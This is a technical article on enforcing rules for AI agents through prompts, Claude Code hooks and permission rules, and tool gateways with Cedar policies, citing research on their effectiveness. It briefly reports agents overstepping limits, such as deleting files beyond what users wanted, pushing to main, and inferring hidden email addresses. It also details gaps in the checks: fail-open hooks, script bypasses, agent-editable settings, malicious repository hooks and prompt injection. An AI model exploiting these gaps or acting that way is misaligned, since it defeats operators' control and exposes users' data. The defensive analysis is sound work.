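Finally, some teams mistake a written instruction for an enforced rule. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. If a team writes "never read .env" in CLAUDE.md but sets no matching permission rule, the agent can still read the file.

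### What a prompt can do for the five rules

Rule 5, on explaining one's reasoning, belongs in the prompt, but it should be specific. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined whether a chatbot that helps people reflect followed its system prompt. When told to avoid long responses, the chatbot averaged 3.8 sentences per turn. In a second study, with a limit of two sentences, it averaged 2.3. It followed none of the rules about its general manner, and it praised the user in half of its turns even after a firm instruction not to. "Before the first edit, write two sentences on what you will change and why" is therefore likely to work better than "explain your reasoning", although an agent can still write two sentences that explain nothing.

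The sentence that states rule 1 can also name the permitted alternative, a separate branch. A capable model will probably follow the rule most of the time. It is most likely to break the rule when pushing to main is the only way left to finish the task, or when the user asks for an immediate release.

The prompt is a good place to give the exact test command, which Rule 2 depends on. Developers will find it hard to tell whether agents comply, because a commit contains no evidence that the tests ran. Voria and colleagues excluded such instructions for that reason. Average compliance with the testing instructions they could check was still only 49.2%, compared with 63.6% for instructions about how to write the code.

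Rule 4 sets the refund limit as a clear number, and the agent can ask for approval before it calls the refund tool. Companies often keep such limits in long manuals. In the benchmark *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), the agent has to search operating procedures of 20 to 124 pages for the clauses that apply, including those that require it to stop. Given the results of Unfinished-Bench, stating the limit in the agent's instructions is safer than leaving it in the manual. But agents broke rules in the same type of conflict that arises when a customer is waiting for $600 and the approver is away, and for payments even a violation rate of a few percent is too high.

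Rule 3 benefits least from being written into the prompt. The instruction can discourage an agent from opening .env or copying a key into a message, but it has no effect on a program that reads the file and sends the data itself.

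## Harness checks before a tool runs

The harness carries out the agent's tool calls, so it can check each call against a rule and block any that break it. The check is ordinary code that works whether or not the model has read the rule. Developers can set it up through hooks or permission rules. Anthropic documents both in detail for Claude Code, which is the main example here.

### How a hook handles a call

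Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than 30 events that can trigger a hook, from session start to session end. The most important for enforcement is PreToolUse, which fires after the model has written a tool call and before Claude Code runs it. Suppose the agent has fixed a bug and calls the shell tool, Bash, to push to main.

1. Claude Code describes the call in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields include the tool's name, the full command, the current directory and the permission mode.
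2. It compares the tool's name with the matcher of each PreToolUse hook. A hook with the matcher `Bash` applies to this call. One with `Edit|Write` applies only to two file-editing tools.
3. It starts the script of each matching hook and passes it the JSON.
4. The script inspects the command and ends with an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 2 refuses the call, and code 0 means that the script has no objection.
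5. After a refusal, Claude Code cancels the call and passes the script's error message to the model, which can then try something else.

If a script exits with code 0, the call still has to pass the permission rules. For finer control, the script can exit with 0 and print a decision: "deny", "ask" (show the user a prompt), "allow" (skip the prompt) or "defer" (hold the call for later). It can also change the call's arguments before the tool runs.

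For rule 1 (never push to main), a developer on macOS or Linux could register this hook in the project's settings file:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/no-push-main.sh",
        "args": [],
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The script itself is short:

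```bash
#!/bin/bash
command=$(jq -er '.tool_input.command') || exit 2
allowed='^git push origin agent/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+$'

if [[ "$command" == *git*push* && ! "$command" =~ $allowed ]]; then
  echo "Blocked: never push to main. Use: git push origin agent/<name>" >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The first command extracts the shell command from the JSON and blocks the call if that fails. The script then blocks any command in which "push" comes after "git", unless the whole command matches one approved form. This also blocks some harmless commands, such as a commit whose message mentions a push. A list of forbidden forms would be hard to complete. For example, a bare `git push` can update main without naming it if main is the current branch. The error message gives the approved form so that the agent can still finish the task.

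Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* says hooks provide "deterministic control". The script above does, but a hook can also leave the decision to a Claude model, or to a second agent that reads files and runs commands before it answers.

### When the hook itself fails

By default, a broken hook in Claude Code fails open. If the script is missing, crashes, prints invalid JSON or exceeds its time limit (ten minutes unless the developer changes it), the tool call continues as if the hook had not blocked it. The same happens if a hook relies on a web service that doesn't respond.

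Exit code 1 also lets the call through, although Unix programs conventionally use it to report failure. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a guide from 2026, calls this the worst trap in the system. A developer who follows the Unix convention will write a hook that detects violations but doesn't block them.

Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, developers can make a hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to "block", as in the example above. To test this, Anthropic suggests leaving the script out and asking the agent to list a directory. If the setting works, Claude Code will refuse.

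The default response to a hook failure varies by setup. A hook written as a function in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of Claude Code, blocks the call when it times out. On a Windows computer without the Git Bash shell, a failing script can also block the call. A team that moves a hook to another setup should test its failure behaviour again.

In early 2026, two other coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and the Cursor editor, also treated exit code 2 as a refusal and let the action continue after other error codes, though Cursor offered a setting to fail closed. Failing open is convenient for the many hooks that only format code or send notifications, because a typo in one doesn't stop all work, but it's the wrong default for a hook that enforces a rule.

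### Permission rules

A permission rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern for its arguments. `Bash(git push *)`, for example, covers shell commands that begin with "git push". Each rule belongs to one of three lists. Deny rules block the call, ask rules require the user's approval, and allow rules let the call run without it.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are. If a developer denies `Bash(git push *)` and allows `Bash(git push origin agent/*)`, the deny rule blocks every push, even to the agent's own branches. Permission rules therefore can't easily express "no pushes except these", which the hook above does in one condition. A deny rule for commands that end in "main" would allow pushes to other branches but miss the bare `git push`. An ask rule for all pushes is a workable compromise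 if somebody is there to answer.

The order also applies across settings files. A deny rule in any of them beats an allow rule in any other, so a developer can't use personal settings to permit something the project denies. Companies can also deliver managed settings, which users can't override.

Anthropic's Claude Code splits a compound shell command into its parts before matching it against rules, so a deny rule for a push still applies when the push follows a test run on the same line. It also removes common wrappers, such as the one that puts a time limit on a command. Where there is doubt, it applies deny rules broadly and allow rules narrowly. It refuses a compound command if any part is forbidden, and an allow rule for one part doesn't permit the whole command unless every other part is also permitted. Similarly, for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, a deny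 rule applies if either the link or its target matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do.

When no rule matches, the permission mode applies. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs most shell commands. But in every mode, it generally doesn't ask before running some commands that it treats as read-only, including `cat`, which prints a file. An agent can therefore read `.env` without asking unless someone has written a rule against it.

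### How hooks and rules combine

Guides to Claude Code disagree about whether to trust hooks or permission rules. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* calls hooks the only layer that "guarantees anything". Morph, a vendor, recommends a hook to keep the agent from reading .env and calls it "the only reliable block" because, it says, other parts of the system can get around permission rules. But Anthropic advises developers to use the permission system for a hard allow or deny.

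Anthropic's advice concerns a hook's optional `if` condition, which starts the hook only for commands that match a pattern. Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort. A script that runs for every shell command and inspects the text itself doesn't depend on the filter, and Anthropic recommends hooks for that kind of inspection.

According to the official pages, Claude Code runs hooks before it applies its permission rules. If a hook refuses a tool call, the call is blocked even if an allow rule matches. If a hook returns "allow", Claude Code still applies the deny and ask rules.

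| The hook's answer | A deny rule matches | An ask rule matches | Only an allow rule matches | No rule matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deny | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Ask | Refused | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Allow | Refused | Prompt | Runs | Runs, with a few exceptions |
| No objection | Refused | Prompt | Runs | The permission mode decides |

One exception is plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to prepare changes without making them. A hook can't approve a file edit in that mode. If several hooks apply to one call, all of them run, and the most restrictive result applies.

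A deny rule or a hook can therefore block a call even if the other allows it. The one exception involves mods, which are plugins that users can install and that run inside Claude Code's own process. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused if the computer has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a company login. A company that relies on deny rules or hooks therefore needs managed settings.

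Morph's example also shows why a hook isn't always stronger than a permission rule. When a user types @ and a file's name in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's contents while it builds the prompt. The model makes no tool call, so no PreToolUse hook runs. A permission rule that denies reading .env does apply to such mentions, although Anthropic promises only best-effort enforcement.

### What a tool-call check misses

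Some developers say that hooks can't be bypassed, which is largely true for calls that match the hook. Prompt injection may change what the model asks for, but the hook still runs, and a call it blocks stays blocked even in the mode that skips permission prompts. For file operations, Claude Code converts the path to its full form before the hook runs, so the agent can't avoid a match by writing the same path differently.

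Hooks and permission rules check the text of a tool call, so they don't reliably control the effect that a rule is about. The same effect can come from a call with different text or from no tool call at all. Anthropic says that a shell permission rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Someone can start the same program with a command that the rule's pattern doesn't match.

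A broader pattern doesn't catch indirect actions, such as a test that opens .env or contacts a server. In Claude Code, a rule against reading .env covers the file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. *ActPlane*'s experiments, described later, measure how often text patterns fail this way.

A hook on one tool can also miss the same action done through another. If the agent has an MCP tool for the code host, it may be able to change the main branch without using the shell, so a hook on Bash won't run. Anthropic gives an example hook that protects .env from the two file-editing tools, but warns that Claude can still change the file with shell commands. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the coding agents they tested.

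Claude Code can detect some of these effects afterwards. One kind of hook runs whenever a chosen file changes on disk, whichever program changed it, and another can inspect the whole project each time the agent finishes a turn. Developers can then restore an earlier version of the code, but detection comes too late to stop a password from leaking.

### Two research systems

AgentSpec and Progent replace separate scripts and patterns with a small language for rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives every rule three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to test, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, take another action or have the model re-examine its plan, and only the last makes enforcement depend on a model's judgment.

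In the AgentSpec paper's tests on agents that run code, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, they identified about 87% of the risky code. Having a model write the rules could save work, since somebody has to supply project-specific facts for most of them. But if the model makes a mistake in a fixed rule, the harness will repeat it on every call.

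*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle of least privilege to agents. A policy, enforced by a deterministic check, specifies which tools the agent may call and what conditions their arguments must meet. For example, it could permit payments only to known recipients.

Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and similar tasks while some tool results contain prompt injections. In the revised evaluation, Progent's policies reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%.

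That is a strong result for a check that runs before a tool does, but AgentDojo favors this kind of check. Its agents act through typed tools and have no shell, so nearly every harmful effect requires a visible call with named arguments. The 1.0% therefore can't be applied to a coding agent, which can put the harmful action inside a script. A policy also can't stop an injected request for something it permits, such as a payment to a known recipient for a reason the attacker made up.

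### When a person or a model decides

An ask rule lets a person decide, and that person can consider things that a pattern doesn't cover. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they receive more, which it calls approval fatigue.

A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure how well users decide, Anthropic would have to know how often they approved something harmful. Still, a person who has just approved 30 test runs is likely to approve the next command quickly, even if it needs careful review. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each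 action to watching for problems, which works only if they notice a problem in time.

Anthropic's response is auto mode, in which a model called a classifier judges whether actions are acceptable, in place of the user. According to Anthropic, it catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviours before they take effect. These are actions that go beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting files to make room for the agent's work.

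The figure comes from the product's maker and doesn't measure how much legitimate work the classifier stops. It also can't be compared directly with Progent's 1.0%, because overeager actions, in which an agent goes too far in carrying out a real request, are a different problem from prompt injections.

The classifier can catch a harmful command that no fixed rule covers, but it may miss one that a rule would always stop. Developers can use both, because deny rules still apply in auto mode and ask rules still trigger a prompt. A team could leave ordinary commands to the classifier and write explicit rules for the few actions where a mistake would be unacceptable. Users would then see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

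Anthropic lists cases in which auto mode denies a call because the classifier has produced no verdict. The classifier therefore fails closed in at least some cases, unlike an ordinary hook, which lets the call proceed when it fails.

### Common mistakes

Many mistakes come from names. In a hook, the matcher `mcp__memory` covers no tools, because Claude Code compares it with complete tool names. To cover all tools of the "memory" MCP server, a developer has to write `mcp__memory__.*`. In a permission rule, however, the short form does cover the whole server, so someone who copies a working name from a rule into a hook can end up with a hook that never runs. MCP servers that come with a plugin have longer names that include the plugin's name, so a matcher written for the short name misses them.

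The tool's name can also depend on the operating system. On Windows, Claude usually runs commands through a tool called PowerShell if it is available, and some computers have no Bash tool. A hook that matches only Bash never runs on those computers. If a company's developers use different operating systems, the rule may work for only some of them.

Permission rules can also fail without an obvious sign. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)`, which appears to cover writing to files in the docs folder, but it never checks file edits against that rule. The correct form is `Edit(docs/**)`. When it loads a settings file, it skips rules for MCP tools that contain a pattern in parentheses, though it lists them as invalid when an interactive session starts. A path that begins with a single slash doesn't start at the root of the disk. In a user's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)`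 protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory, but not the project's secrets folder.

A hook can run and produce the right decision but still have no effect. If the user's shell prints a greeting before the script prints its JSON, Claude Code treats all the output as plain text. The exit code is 0, so the call continues and no error appears. The call also continues without an error if the decision is in the wrong place in the JSON. These faults are hard to find by reading the configuration. The reliable way to find them is to try a call that the hook should refuse, on each kind of computer the team uses.

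Developers who are tired of permission prompts may switch to bypassPermissions mode, which skips them, including those that normally protect the project's git data and Claude Code's own settings. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't do damage. A setting can disable the mode, and users can't override that setting if it is in managed settings.

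Settings that the agent can edit are a deeper problem, since Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof. The hook for rule 1 and its script are both files in the project. Claude Code normally picks up changes to hook settings during a session, so an agent that removed the hook could push a moment later. Claude Code treats its settings folder as a protected path, and a special hook can block changes to the settings, but programs that the agent starts may still reach the files unless the operating system prevents it. The hook for an important rule is safer in managed settings, where other settings files can't switch it off, with its script in a folder that the agent's account can't write to.

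### Hooks that arrive with a repository

A project's settings file can contain hooks, which are programs that the harness starts by itself. Anyone who downloads a repository may therefore download hooks with it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer cloned a repository to review somebody's changes. When Claude Code started, it read the project's settings and ran an attacker's hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

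Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the trust prompt before it reads and runs a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's computer.

Today Claude Code also holds back a project's allow rules until the user has trusted the folder, but applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, because those can only restrict the agent. In non-interactive mode, which automated jobs use, a repository's hooks can still run without a trust prompt. Anthropic recommends that users decide beforehand what a repository they didn't write may run, and switch off hooks or ignore the project's settings when they start the job. Switching off hooks in personal settings isn't enough, because the project's settings take precedence and can switch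 them back on.

### The five rules in the harness

The hook shown earlier enforces rule 1 against ordinary mistakes, such as an agent pushing to main because that looks like the quickest way to finish. It doesn't catch a push from inside a script. Branch protection at the code host stops both kinds of push, because it checks the change to the branch.

Enforcing rule 2 (run the tests before committing) requires a record of earlier actions. One hook can run after each successful test command and save a fingerprint of the project's files (a short code computed from their contents). A second hook runs before each commit and blocks it if the fingerprint has changed. Comparing fingerprints is more reliable than watching for edits, because agents can also change files through the shell. Claude Code can list the files that a shell command changed, but Anthropic warns against using that list to enforce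 a policy.

Alternatively, the hook can run the tests itself whenever the agent tries to commit. This means the developer doesn't have to trust any record, but every commit takes longer. If the tests exceed the hook's time limit, Claude Code lets the untested commit through unless `onFailure` is set to "block". Both versions have to recognise the commit in the text of a command, and neither detects whether the agent has weakened the tests.

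For rule 5 (explain your reasoning before making changes), a hook could check the conversation transcript for an explanation before the first edit. But Claude Code writes the transcript to disk with a delay, so the hook could read it before the latest messages appear and refuse an edit that the agent has just explained. A sentence in the prompt remains the better choice for this rule.

A deny rule on reading .env partly enforces rule 3. It stops the agent's file tools and the usual shell commands from reading the passwords, while still letting the program under test load them. But the harness can't track the passwords once that program loads them, and the program may send them to another computer.

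Rule 4 (no refund of $500 or more without approval) fits a hook well. Permission rules can compare an argument with fixed text but can't test whether a number is at least 500. A hook can match the refund tool by its full name, read the amount and return "ask" for large refunds. This asks for approval from whoever is running the session, who may have no authority over refunds. In non-interactive mode, the hook can return "defer" instead. Claude Code then ends the turn but keeps the call, so that the company's software can get an answer from the right person and resume. The hook covers only agents that run in this harness with this configuration, so it doesn't check an agent that reaches the same refund server from a different harness.

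## Gateways in front of tool servers

A company that runs agents in several harnesses can send all their calls through one gateway, a proxy in front of the tool servers, and set the refund limit there. The main example in this section is AgentCore, a platform for running agents made by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer-service agent requests a refund of $450 on order 12345. A gateway can handle the call in six steps. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes the first three for AgentCore.

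1. The gateway identifies the caller from a signed token that comes with the request and contains facts such as the username "refund-agent". The model writes the arguments of the tool call but not the token, so injected text can't change who is asking.
2. It translates the call into terms that a policy can use: a principal (who is asking), an action (process a refund), a resource (in AgentCore, the gateway itself) and the arguments (order 12345, amount 450).
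3. It evaluates the policy and permits or refuses the call. Some gateways can also hold a call until somebody approves it.
4. It may narrow a permitted request, for example by limiting a search to one team's records.
5. It calls the tool server with a credential that the agent never receives.
6. It filters the response before the model receives it, for example by removing a customer's email address.

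AgentCore's ordinary policies don't filter responses, because their conditions can read a tool's input but not its output, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. To check outputs, deployers have to add guardrails, which are model-based detectors for problems such as prompt injection and sensitive data. AWS connected guardrails to AgentCore policies in June 2026. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway from the data company Redpanda that performs all six steps under fixed rules.

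The fifth step limits what an attacker can steal by keeping access keys in the gateway instead of the coding agent, since injected text may cause an agent to send out a key it holds. agentgateway (2026), the maker of another gateway, describes two ways to do this. For some services, the gateway can exchange the agent's own token for one that the service accepts and attach it to the outgoing request. GitHub and Slack, among others, require a token that the user has approved in a browser, so the gateway must obtain it once and store it.

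The credential store also needs protection. The gateway in Permit.io's *Credentials & Connections* keeps stored credentials in plain text unless the deployer has enabled its vault, in which case it encrypts them. Even then, a hijacked agent can ask the gateway to use a credential, so the policy has to limit that use.

### The refund limit in Cedar

AgentCore policies use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization rules. This policy, adapted from AWS's own example, sets the limit in rule 4 (no refund of $500 or more without approval):

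```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ID>"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

The first part specifies the type of caller, the operation and the gateway. The conditions require an amount below 500 and the username "refund-agent", which comes from the token. The $450 request meets all of them, so the gateway permits it. A $500 request fails the first condition. If no other policy permits it, the gateway refuses it, because Cedar denies by default.

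A company can also write `forbid` policies, for instance to block refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If one matches, Cedar refuses the call even if another policy permits it. The decision is deterministic and doesn't depend on the order of the policies.

Even a one-line comparison can get a rule slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets a limit of "$500 or less", but its policy tests for less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. That test happens to be correct for rule 4. An AWS analysis tool can find Cedar policies that permit everything or contradict themselves, but no such tool can work out which limit the company intended.

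This policy cannot approve a larger refund, because plain Cedar considers only the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension, written in a language called Dogwood, that lets decisions depend on earlier events. In its example, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the past hour. A similar policy could permit a refund of $500 or more after an approval for the same order and amount. The approval tool must get its answer from a person, or the agent could approve its own request. The company also needs to limit each approval to one refund, since a repeated request within the hour would match the same approval.

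Temporal policies cover only events within a session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. A new session starts with an empty history. This is safe for approvals, because the gateway refuses an action if it finds no approval. But running totals also restart from zero, so an agent could refund $400 on an order in one session and another $400 in the next. The payment system is a better place to check the total because it records every refund.

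InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports two further drawbacks. Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions, and a policy that is correct for calls made one after another can fail when an agent makes them in parallel. For example, if a policy counts only completed refunds, it may count none when it checks each of two requests sent at the same moment. AWS advises waiting for the first response before sending a call that depends on it.

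### Why hiding a tool isn't enough

When an agent asks for its list of tools, AgentCore leaves out any tool that the current policies would always refuse. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists. Hiding tools saves the agent some futile attempts, but the model may still learn a tool's name from an instruction file or injected text. If the gateway only edited the list, a call with that name would succeed. Millstone and colleagues conclude that any tool that remains callable needs a check when the call is made. AgentCore makes this check as well as filtering the list.

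Hiding a tool also can't enforce most rules about its arguments. The refund tool must stay in the list for small refunds, so only a check on the amount can stop a large one.

### When a model judges the call

Google Cloud offers a gateway check in which a model makes the decision. According to *Configure semantic governance policies*, a deployer writes a rule in plain English, and a policy engine applies it to each tool call the agent's model proposes. By default, the engine also considers whether the call fits the user's request, and can refuse a call that breaks no written rule. It logs a verdict and a short rationale for each call.

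This check can catch errors that the Cedar policy can't. Suppose a user asks for a delivery date, but injected text in the order notes makes the agent request a $450 refund. Cedar permits the refund because the amount is below the limit. A model that compares the call with the user's request could detect that the user didn't ask for a refund.

However, this check isn't deterministic, and a cleverly written request may mislead the model. The model also uses computing power on rules that don't need judgment. In Google's sample log, the engine used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund, and the constraint mentioned in the log is on the length of the order ID, which ordinary code could check exactly. A deployer can enforce the refund limit with a fixed rule and use a model to judge intent.

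AgentCore now allows such combinations. A guardrail condition compares a model's score for, say, violent content with a fixed threshold such as 0.7. Because the score comes from a model, AWS's promise of deterministic enforcement applies only to policies without these conditions.

### An owner's policy that an agent's policy can only narrow

A company's data owners and agent builders may want different limits on what agents can do. In Redpanda's design, the data owner writes a policy that sets the maximum permissions for any agent. Agent builders can add a policy for their own agent, but it can only remove permissions.

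The gateway combines the two policies by choosing the more restrictive result at each step. If one permits a call and the other holds it for approval, the gateway holds it. Suppose the owner's policy lets agents list issues that match a query *q*, up to *n* records, with the fields in a set *F*. The policy for one agent adds the condition *t*, that the issues belong to a certain team. It also sets a maximum of 100 records and its own set of visible fields, *G*. The combined policy gives:

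- query: *q* and *t*
- maximum number of records: min(*n*, 100)
- visible fields: *F* ∩ *G*

None of these results can exceed what the owner allows. If *T*(owner) is the set of exchanges the owner's policy permits, and *T*(both) is the set that remains after adding the agent's policy, then *T*(both) ⊆ *T*(owner). No policy can let the gateway do more than is permitted by its credential for the backend, the system behind the tool.

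Millstone and colleagues prove this guarantee for individual calls under five conditions.

1. The platform identifies the agent outside the call's arguments. Every request and response passes through the gateway, which recognises every field that a policy may need.
2. The gateway refuses any call that no owner rule permits. The policies, the credential and the list of known fields stay the same throughout the comparison.
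3. Adding a condition to a query really narrows it. The gateway enforces the maximum number of records itself, and it filters records before removing fields from them.
4. The gateway drops a field from an update only if the backend then keeps the stored value. It never inserts default values.
5. Outside information, such as the history of earlier calls, stays fixed while the gateway decides, and a held call sends nothing to the backend. Before a held call resumes, an authorized person must approve that exact call by a deadline, and it may run only once.

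The first condition includes complete mediation, so the proof assumes the property that is hardest to achieve in practice. The proof also gives no protection if the owner sets the limit too high.

### Testing prompt rules with and without a gateway

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of this gateway on 71 tasks. The agents worked with simulated versions of the issue tracker Jira and the IT support system ServiceNow. The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted each request to the agent's last reply. The researchers ran every task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and setup, for a total of 3,621 trials.

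In the raw setup, the agent had its tools and a minimal prompt. The prompt-only setup added six rules about handling data. A third setup kept those rules and added the gateway.

The main measure was trace failure, which the researchers determined from logs without using a language model as a judge. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, the final answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change took effect in the backend. A language model separately judged whether the agent had done what the user asked.

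| Share of trials | Raw agent | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace failure of any kind | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change in the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The prompt rules mainly changed what the agents wrote in their answers. They had little effect on what reached the model, and often could not have had any, because when a tool returns a whole record, the protected fields enter the model's context before the model can act. Part of the drop in trace failures therefore comes from removing those fields before the model sees them, which only a filter can do. For rules about actions, forbidden changes are the fairer comparison. The prompt rules reduced these from 8.1% to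 5.5%, and the gateway reduced them to zero.

Some scenarios had up to 12 similar tasks and others had only one, so scenarios with more tasks count for more in the raw percentages. The researchers' main analysis weights every scenario equally and compares the same tasks with and without the gateway. In this analysis, the gateway reduced trace failures by an estimated 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The reduction was clear for each of the four models.

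In the tasks with an adaptive attacker, the gateway also reduced trace failures from 74.9% of completed runs with prompt rules alone to 0.9%.

The drop in fulfilled tasks is harder to interpret. The policy was designed to refuse 10 of the 71 tasks and hold 2 for approval, but the judge still counted the requested operation as part of the task. Agents behind the gateway fulfilled none of those 12 tasks. They fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the gateway changed the request or response, and 90.0% of the five in which it should have changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the gateway would disrupt ordinary work.

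A stricter measure counted only permitted work that the agent completed without a trace failure or any other disclosure of protected information. The share that qualified rose from 22.0% with prompt rules alone to 58.9% with the gateway.

### How much depends on filtering responses

To find out which functions mattered, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the six prompt rules and added the gateway's functions in stages. With prompt rules alone, about 38% of trials had no trace failure. Letting the gateway refuse calls, narrow queries and filter out whole records raised the figure to only 46.7%. Removing protected fields raised it to 69.4%. Masking further fields and limiting which fields the agent could write raised it to 88.6%. Masking patterns such as passwords within ordinary text raised it to 100%.

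A gateway that only permits or refuses calls therefore can't be expected to achieve the same results on tasks like these. This limitation matters less for refunds, because the rule applies to the request and the refund amount is one of its arguments.

Checking the answer afterwards was much less effective. When a second model reviewed what the agent wrote but not its tool calls, trace failures occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the reviewer acted only after the tools had run. The review also required 930 extra model calls, while the gateway required none.

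### What got through

In 4 of 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the final answer contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. The agents worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why they wouldn't reveal it.

In another trial, the agent searched on the hidden email field. The gateway removed the addresses from the results but left the number of matching records visible. The agent could learn what the hidden addresses contained by searching for different pieces of text and checking the number of matches. The logs showed no failure because no protected value had appeared in full.

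In both cases, the gateway removed the value but left information related to it, so the result fell short of noninterference. Millstone and colleagues suggest defences such as giving only rough counts or limiting the number of searches, but did not test them.

### How far the results apply

The researchers work for Redpanda, which sells a system of this kind. Their team wrote both the policies and the tasks, and chose tasks that should trigger a policy. A real company's policies probably won't fit its agents' work as closely. The simulated backends left out complications such as formatted text and deeply nested records.

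One simulated backend violated the third condition of the proof. In 116 trials of the main comparison, it couldn't process the combined query, and in 65 of these it used a broader filter instead. Excluding all 116 trials only lowers the estimate from 41.2 to 40.5 points, but the error shows that a backend can undo a restriction that the gateway has applied correctly.

The tested version could hold a call for approval but couldn't resume it, so the experiment provides no evidence about the approvals that rule 4 depends on.

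### Can a prompt get past the policy?

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at AWS, prints AWS's refund policy and claims that "no errant prompt, context, or memory can bypass this policy". He is right about the decision itself. The policy engine uses the token and the arguments, so nothing in the model's context can make it treat 600 as less than 500.

But the agent must have no other way to reach the payment system. In Brooker's design, the environment that runs the agent blocks network traffic to every destination except the gateway. AWS says its enforcement covers the tool traffic that goes through the gateway. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may have a shell and a saved login for the code host, which let it contact the host directly. It may also use a tool server that the harness starts on the same laptop, and calls to that server never pass through the gateway. Network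 restrictions, covered in the next section, can close such routes.

Keeping credentials at the gateway also blocks some ways around it. An agent may be able to connect directly to the payment system, but the payment system will reject its request if only the gateway has a valid credential. This fails if the agent can find another valid credential, for instance in a .env file.

A prompt can also change which permitted actions the agent requests. Injected text might lead it to refund $450 on the wrong order, which the policy would permit. The agent might also have another permitted tool with a similar effect, such as one that issues store credit. Brooker acknowledges that the tools themselves must be safe against misuse. He also mentions a stricter rule of one refund per order, but the policy he prints checks only the username and the amount, so it would permit several refunds on the same order.

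His claim is strongest for an agent that has a few typed tools, no shell and no other network access. Many customer-service agents could work this way, but most coding agents need a shell.

### Mistakes that leave gaps

A gateway can check only the operations and fields that it recognises. If the refund tool accepts a second amount as a "goodwill bonus", a policy that checks only the first amount won't limit the bonus. AgentCore generates its list of operations and input fields from the tools' own descriptions, which helps, but someone must still notice that the new field involves money. Units can also cause errors. If a tool counts in cents, `amount < 500` sets a limit of $5.

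Filtering responses is harder because most tools don't declare what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools (about 13%) on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared an output schema. The MCP standard didn't support output schemas until mid-2025. Without a schema, someone has to list the fields by hand and update the list whenever the server changes. The alternative is to search the text for patterns that look like secrets, but this will miss some secrets.

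A policy may also run without blocking anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a mode for testing in which AgentCore records what a policy would have done. Deployers can set this mode for one policy or for the whole engine that evaluates the policies. If the engine is in log-only mode, none of its policies block calls, even those set to enforce. AWS's sample output lists a log-only policy as "ACTIVE", so that status does not mean that a policy blocks calls. Policies and engines both enforce by default, so the usual mistake is forgetting to switch back after a test.

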